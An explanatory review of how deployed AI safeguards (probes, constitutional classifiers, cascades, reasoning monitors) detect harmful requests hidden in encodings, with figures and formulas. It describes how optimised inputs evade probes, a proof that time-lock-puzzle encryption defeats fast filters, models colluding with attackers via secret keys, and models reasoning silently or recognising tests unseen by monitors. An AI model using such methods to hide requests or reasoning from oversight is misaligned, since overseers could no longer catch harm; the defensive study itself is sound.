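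A prompt's average entropy was an unreliable sign of harm, so the researchers looked at how entropy changed from token to token. Their best measure on two of the three models was monotonicity, the share of steps on which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts for the model being tested. For Llama and Qwen, that direction is down. If the entropies at five tokens are 5, 4, 4.5, 3 and 2, entropy falls on three of the four steps, so the score is 0.75.

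The first comparison used three collections of harmful prompts and two collections of ordinary benign ones, at a layer about 69% of the way through each model. The second replaced the benign prompts with those from JailbreakBench, which are harmless but close in style and subject to harmful requests. The table gives the mean AUROC for monotonicity.

| Model | Ordinary benign prompts | JailbreakBench benign prompts |
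|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.759 | 0.436 |

An AUROC of 0.348 is worse than guessing. The detector scored the harmless prompt as more harmful than the harmful one in about 65% of pairs. For one collection of harmful prompts, Llama's AUROC fell to 0.090, so the detector ranked 91% of pairs in the wrong order. Reversing the score wouldn't help, because the detector would then fail on ordinary prompts.

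Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the method detects how a prompt is put together, whether or not it is harmful. They point out that most users write ordinary prompts, so the failure may not cause many false alarms in practice. That defence wouldn't help much with encoded requests, because a harmless request in Base64 has nearly the same form as a harmful one.

The study didn't test encodings, and most of its harmful prompts were undisguised requests. It used base versions of Llama and Gemma and didn't compare its method with simple measures such as prompt length. Its high scores are therefore poor evidence that middle layers still represent harmful intent when a prompt is obfuscated.

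Probes trained on hidden states can pick up differences between collections too. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a middle-layer probe separated harmful from benign prompts in the same benchmark with an AUROC of 0.933, and two harmless collections with an AUROC of 0.792. An early-layer probe was better at telling the harmless collections apart (0.866) than at separating harmful from benign prompts (0.643).

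### Inputs and models optimised against a probe

All the failures so far can happen by accident, but someone who can test prompts against a probe, or train the model against it, can also cause failures deliberately. If the model still produces a harmful answer, the relevant content must affect its computation somewhere, but it may lie along directions that the probe doesn't measure, so the probe's score looks benign. When a probe fails because the model can't read a code, the prompt is at least visibly encoded.

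Published tests, including *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) and *RL-Obfuscation* (2025), show that optimisation can defeat probes. The middle-layer probe in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts adapted to get past the safeguards.

In *RL-Obfuscation*, monitors that averaged over tokens failed, while those that used the highest token score or learned which tokens to weight held up. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* reports that reading several layers and reading the generated answer both made monitors harder to evade. High token scores also caused the false alarms in Doda's experiment, so a more robust monitor may raise more false alarms on ordinary traffic.

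### What a filter with less computing power can't do

Filters outside the model face a more basic limit. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some language models no fast prompt filter can work, however well its developers train it. The result rests on these assumptions:

- The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
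- Its developers can send the model prompts and study the answers, but the filter can't use the model's internals when it judges a request.
- The filter must let through nearly all prompts from a source of varied, innocent text.
- Time-lock puzzles exist.

A time-lock puzzle is quick to make and slow to solve. The best-known version asks for the value of

f(n, r) = r^(2ᵗ) mod n

where n is the product of two secret prime numbers and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Without the primes, the only known approach is to square r again and again, t times in all, and extra computers don't help because each step needs the result of the one before.

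A tiny example has n = 33, r = 2 and t = 10. Squaring 2 ten times, and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33 each time, gives 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and 16. Someone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can instead divide the exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 and keep the remainder, 4. They then need only 2⁴, which is also 16. In a real puzzle the primes are enormous and t is large, so this shortcut can save minutes or hours of work.

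In the proof, the sender encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's answer as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request then replace the random choices a text generator makes, so the generator's output looks like an innocent prompt. The model recovers the puzzle, solves it, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the answer it can't distinguish the prompt from innocent text.

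According to the theorem, for any source of varied innocent prompts, there exist a language model and a second source, about as fast as the first, whose prompts make that model produce harmful output. The two sources are indistinguishable to any filter significantly faster than the model.

The proof uses an artificial model that Ball and colleagues designed to find and solve such puzzles, and they acknowledge that its behaviour is contrived. The theorem doesn't show that any existing model can be attacked this way, and it doesn't apply to Base64 or ROT13, which a filter can decode almost instantly. In practice, this means a filter needs enough computing power to do whatever decoding the model can do, and making the model stronger without improving the filter widens the gap between what the two can decode.

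Two further theorems apply even when the filter has much more time, but they assume that the model cooperates with the attacker. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, or the model holds the private key matching a public one, no filter with a realistic amount of computing power can detect the hidden requests, under standard cryptographic assumptions. This is a little like a customer fine-tuning a model on a private cipher, though a company that hosts the model can still inspect its hidden states.

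Unlike an external filter, a monitor that reads hidden states can use what the model has already computed. Once the model has solved the puzzle, the request exists somewhere in its activations, and a probe could in principle find it with little extra computation. The theorem about fast filters doesn't rule this out, but it doesn't show that a probe would succeed either, since the request could be in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

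The monitor gains this advantage only if it keeps reading while the model reasons and answers. A probe that checks the prompt before the answer starts can draw on only a single pass through the layers. If the model needs thousands of written steps to recover the request, the probe has far less computation available than the model will eventually use, much like the fast filter in the theorem. Access to the model's weights wouldn't help, because solving the puzzle takes time and the weights contain no secret that would shorten it.

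## How do deployed safeguards deal with encoded requests?

Companies that offer frontier models usually supplement refusals with classifiers that read the conversation, probes that read the model's hidden states, and monitors that read its written reasoning. Most of these safeguards target jailbreaks in general, and the main published results don't give separate figures for encoded requests. We therefore have to judge mainly from each safeguard's design how well it handles them.

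### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic's current approach began with *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025), which placed one classifier on a Claude model's input and another on its output. Both are fine-tuned language models. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules for what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, for example, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

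The researchers produced the training data in four steps:

1. A model trained to be helpful but not to refuse writes requests that cover the rules, then harmless and harmful answers to them.
2. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. The examples go through translation, paraphrase, known jailbreak techniques and combinations of these, all of which keep the meaning.
4. A model writes further attacks from descriptions of known techniques.

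The third step could teach a classifier to recognise forbidden content in disguised text, or merely to flag any disguised text. The latter is easier to learn if harmful training examples are disguised more often than harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues withhold some training details for security reasons, so how often each kind is disguised is unknown.

They also trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication, as well as requests for answers that nobody could understand without seeing the request. It can therefore stop some coded exchanges without decoding them, but it might also stop a harmless cipher game.

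After every token, the output classifier estimates whether the full answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the score passes a threshold. If the model decodes a Base64 request and answers in plain English, the classifier doesn't need to decode the request.

In a test of prototype classifiers, people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype refused too many ordinary requests, so the researchers trained a version based on Claude 3.5 Haiku that needed less computation. The human test did not cover this version. In an automated test, the system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with the new classifiers, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers raised refusals on real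 traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation.

### Judging an answer together with its request

An answer can be hard to judge without the request that explains its terms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier. This classifier processes the request first, then evaluates the request and answer together as each new batch of tokens arrives.

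This gives the safeguard a second chance to catch a disguised request. Cunningham and colleagues found that some of these requests became detectable only when the model began to answer, because the answer resembled the ciphers that the classifier had learned to block. They also note that a classifier can understand a Base64 answer without using the request.

How safeguards handle encoded requests depends on how well their classifiers can decode them. Anthropic's classifiers are built on Claude Haiku or smaller models and protect larger models, which can decode some ciphers that Haiku can't.

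Disguising requests also makes the model's answers less accurate, which limits their use to an attacker. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 49% and 32.3% under two kinds of disguise. The gap between the two disguises worried the researchers, who expect attackers to look for ones that preserve more of the model's ability.

### A probe across all layers

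Cunningham and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the protected model's hidden states. At each token, the system joins the hidden states from every layer into one long vector, ψ. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, ψ contains 188,416 numbers. The probe's score at token t is

z_t = w · ψ_t + b

The probe let through about 1.4% of attacks when it used all the model's layers, and more when it used fewer. Reading every layer could help with encoded requests, because nobody has to guess which layer the decoded meaning will appear in.

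During training, the researchers averaged the scores over a window of M = 16 tokens, as He and colleagues did, so that one odd token can't decide the result:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−M+1}) / M

If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is −1.375, which the sigmoid turns into 0.20. The token that scored 8 would give more than 0.99 on its own. In use, the system keeps a running average weighted toward recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

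Training also has to deal with the fact that each exchange has only one label. A harmful exchange may open with an innocent greeting, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving the greeting a low score. The researchers therefore weighted the loss (the quantity that training reduces) towards the tokens with the highest scores:

L = Σ w_t · ℓ_t, with w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s/τ)

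Here ℓ_t is the usual penalty at token t, which is −log p for a harmful exchange and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one, where p = sigmoid(z̄_t). The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and the researchers set it to 1.

If the averaged scores at three tokens are −3, 0 and 3, the weights are about 0.002, 0.047 and 0.950, so the last token largely determines the loss. The loss is 0.09 if the exchange is harmful and 2.93 if it is harmless. With equal weights, the loss for the harmful exchange would be 1.26, mostly because of the low score at the start. The weighted loss therefore adds little penalty when the probe scores the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless, but a large penalty for a confident false alarm.

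This should suit an encoded request whose meaning appears only after the model starts to decode it. The probe can give the code a low score at first and a higher one later, while the model is writing.

A probe adds very little computation because the model has already computed the hidden states. For a model of the size above, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model.

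The main comparison used about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work was not in the training data. The researchers set every detector to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The probe did better than the smaller of two text classifiers and almost as well as the larger one, which was built on Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless science requests. Probes built by He and colleagues had similar difficulty with harmless biology.

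Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger text classifier worked better than using either alone. Their mistakes were less alike than those of two text classifiers. Encoded requests are another reason to combine them, because only the probe can use what the protected model has decoded.

### A cheap first stage

Running a strong classifier on every exchange is expensive, and nearly all exchanges are harmless. A cascade saves money by running a cheaper detector on every exchange and passing only the suspicious ones to the strong classifier. The first detector can raise many false alarms because its flags don't trigger refusals.

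Cunningham and colleagues first tried this with two text classifiers. The first used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of exchanges. If the second uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the average is 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. Using a probe for the first stage instead takes almost no compute.

In the final system, the probe watches every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The decision on those depends on both scores:

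z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

The table compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons.

| Design | Computation, relative to first row | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
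| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last design uses much less computation than the first, although newer base models and faster software also contributed to the reduction. If the first design uses about as much computation as the 2025 system did, the last one adds less than 1% to the model's own computation.

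The evidence for better robustness is weaker. At the first design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. Still, people spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to all eight questions.

The improvement in refusals is also smaller than the paper suggests. It compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but when the paper tested the designs against each other, the older one refused only 0.073%. Two other designs refused slightly less than the final one.

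The vulnerability counts combine every kind of attack, so they don't show how well any of these systems detects Base64 or a cipher. The refusal figures combine all legitimate traffic. Encoded data is presumably a small part of that traffic, so a system could refuse every harmless Base64 string and still have a low overall refusal rate.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has put probes into the public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The experiments in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tested probes only on the user's input, so the probes could miss a request that the model decodes only while writing its answer.

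The researchers were more concerned with length, since Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. A simple linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99.1% of attacks hidden in long prompts. The probe they selected for further tests, which was trained only on short prompts and looks for the most suspicious stretch of ten tokens, missed 3.0%. Training another type of probe on long prompts gave slightly better overall results, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Averaging would also dilute the signal from a short encoded passage in a large code file, although the passage has to be readable too.

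One test, a little closer to encodings, applied automatic text changes from published jailbreaks to harmful requests. The selected probe missed 2.4% of the altered requests, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, missed 8.7%. The probe did worse than Flash when another model had rewritten the requests to make them less obvious, missing 42.5% compared with Flash's 20.7%.

The paper combines the two in a cascade that differs slightly from Anthropic's. With two thresholds, a and b, the rule for a probe score z is

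- z ≤ a: allow the request
- a < z < b: ask the language model
- z ≥ b: treat the request as an attack

Sending 8% of requests to the language model and relying on the probe for the rest gave a lower error than using either detector alone, although the margins of uncertainty are wide. The probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model.

In both companies' cascades, the stronger model never receives a request that the probe scores as clearly harmless. So a stronger model that could decode a request doesn't help if the protected model hasn't decoded it or the probe can't recognise the decoded content.

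The researchers chose thresholds by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack. The selected probe still flagged 0.7% of short, harmless coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. Some of the coding prompts probably include encoded strings and access keys, but the 0.7% rate doesn't separate them from the rest.

### Reasoning about a request before answering

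A model that reasons before it answers can decode a request before deciding whether to help. In 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, a training method in which the model learns the text of the company's safety rules and how to apply them in its written reasoning. In the paper's opening example, o1 decodes an enciphered request, identifies it as an attempt to trick the model, and refuses. One example doesn't establish a success rate, but it shows how the method could address mismatched generalisation, because the model's ordinary safety training applies again once the request is in plain words.

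This approach could also be the best one for people with legitimate encoded data, since a model that decodes a Base64 string and finds a bread recipe has no reason to refuse. The model has to decode the string correctly, and it has to base its decision on the content rather than on the prompt's mention of a code, which Llama 3.1 8B failed to do in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

A separate monitor can also read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitoring as one of four layers of protection, and the company now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings. The document is mainly about agents that misbehave, but if a model decodes a request in its reasoning, the same kind of monitor could detect the request without needing to know the code.

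A capable model may decode a request without writing the decoded text down, so a monitor that reads only text can miss it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has likewise found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor has to look at the hidden states to catch silent decoding, and Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors of this kind.

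### Translating hidden states into text

A probe returns a score for one property chosen in advance. Newer tools instead describe in words what a hidden state contains.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one such tool. It uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first turns a hidden state into a short description, and the second tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone:

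h → description → ĥ

Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h. If a hidden state contained the idea of bread and the first model's description left it out, the second model would have trouble restoring it, so training would favor descriptions that mention bread. This would hold whether the user wrote "bread" in English or in Base64, provided the protected model had decoded the word.

The training does not directly require the descriptions to be true or even readable, but the researchers found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. Anthropic used the tool in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where it revealed that the model sometimes internally represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The audit examined the model's behaviour, not users' encoded requests.

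The method also takes a lot of computation. Describing a single hidden state in 50 tokens takes roughly as much computation as writing a 50-token answer, because the first model starts as a copy of the protected one. Doing this at every token would be impractical for a service, so it would need a less compute-intensive detector to choose which hidden states to translate.

The Jacobian lens takes less compute because it applies a single linear map at each layer and returns individual words, much like the logit lens. Its map averages measurements of how small changes in a hidden state affect later computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some of those measurements are very noisy. Their improved version groups similar hidden states, gives little weight to groups that produce poor readings, and filters out spurious words. It recovers the intermediate steps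 of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present the work as preliminary.

### Codes, costs and false alarms

The safeguards differ most in which system has to interpret the code. The last column of the table is inferred from their design, because the published results include no false positive rates for harmless encoded data.

| Safeguard | What has to read the code | Extra computation | Likely effect on harmless encoded data |
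|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that decodes first | a decoder for that code | very little | allows it if the decoder works |
| Text classifier for requests and answers | the classifier, unless the answer is in plain text | a second language model | may block it if training taught distrust of codes |
| Probe | the protected model | almost none | may flag it because of its format or subject |
| Reasoning before answering | the protected model | more tokens before the answer | can decode it and help |
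| Translation of hidden states | the protected model | high for full descriptions, low for a lens | can reveal a harmless subject, but may misdescribe it |

Even plain text causes false alarms. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI found that asking "What is protein?" moved a user to a less capable model (*Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*). The same question received a normal answer the next day.

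Anthropic later rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained it. In the company's tests, the retrained classifier sent about 85% fewer biology requests to another model, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic expects some false alarms to remain.

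Retraining can also close a specific gap. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new Fable 5 classifier blocked one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. That result is weak evidence of how well the classifier would handle an unfamiliar code.

When a safeguard wrongly flags a harmless Base64 file, switching the user to another model is much less disruptive than refusing. Base64 is common enough that a somewhat weaker model can probably still read it, so the user would get a worse answer rather than none.
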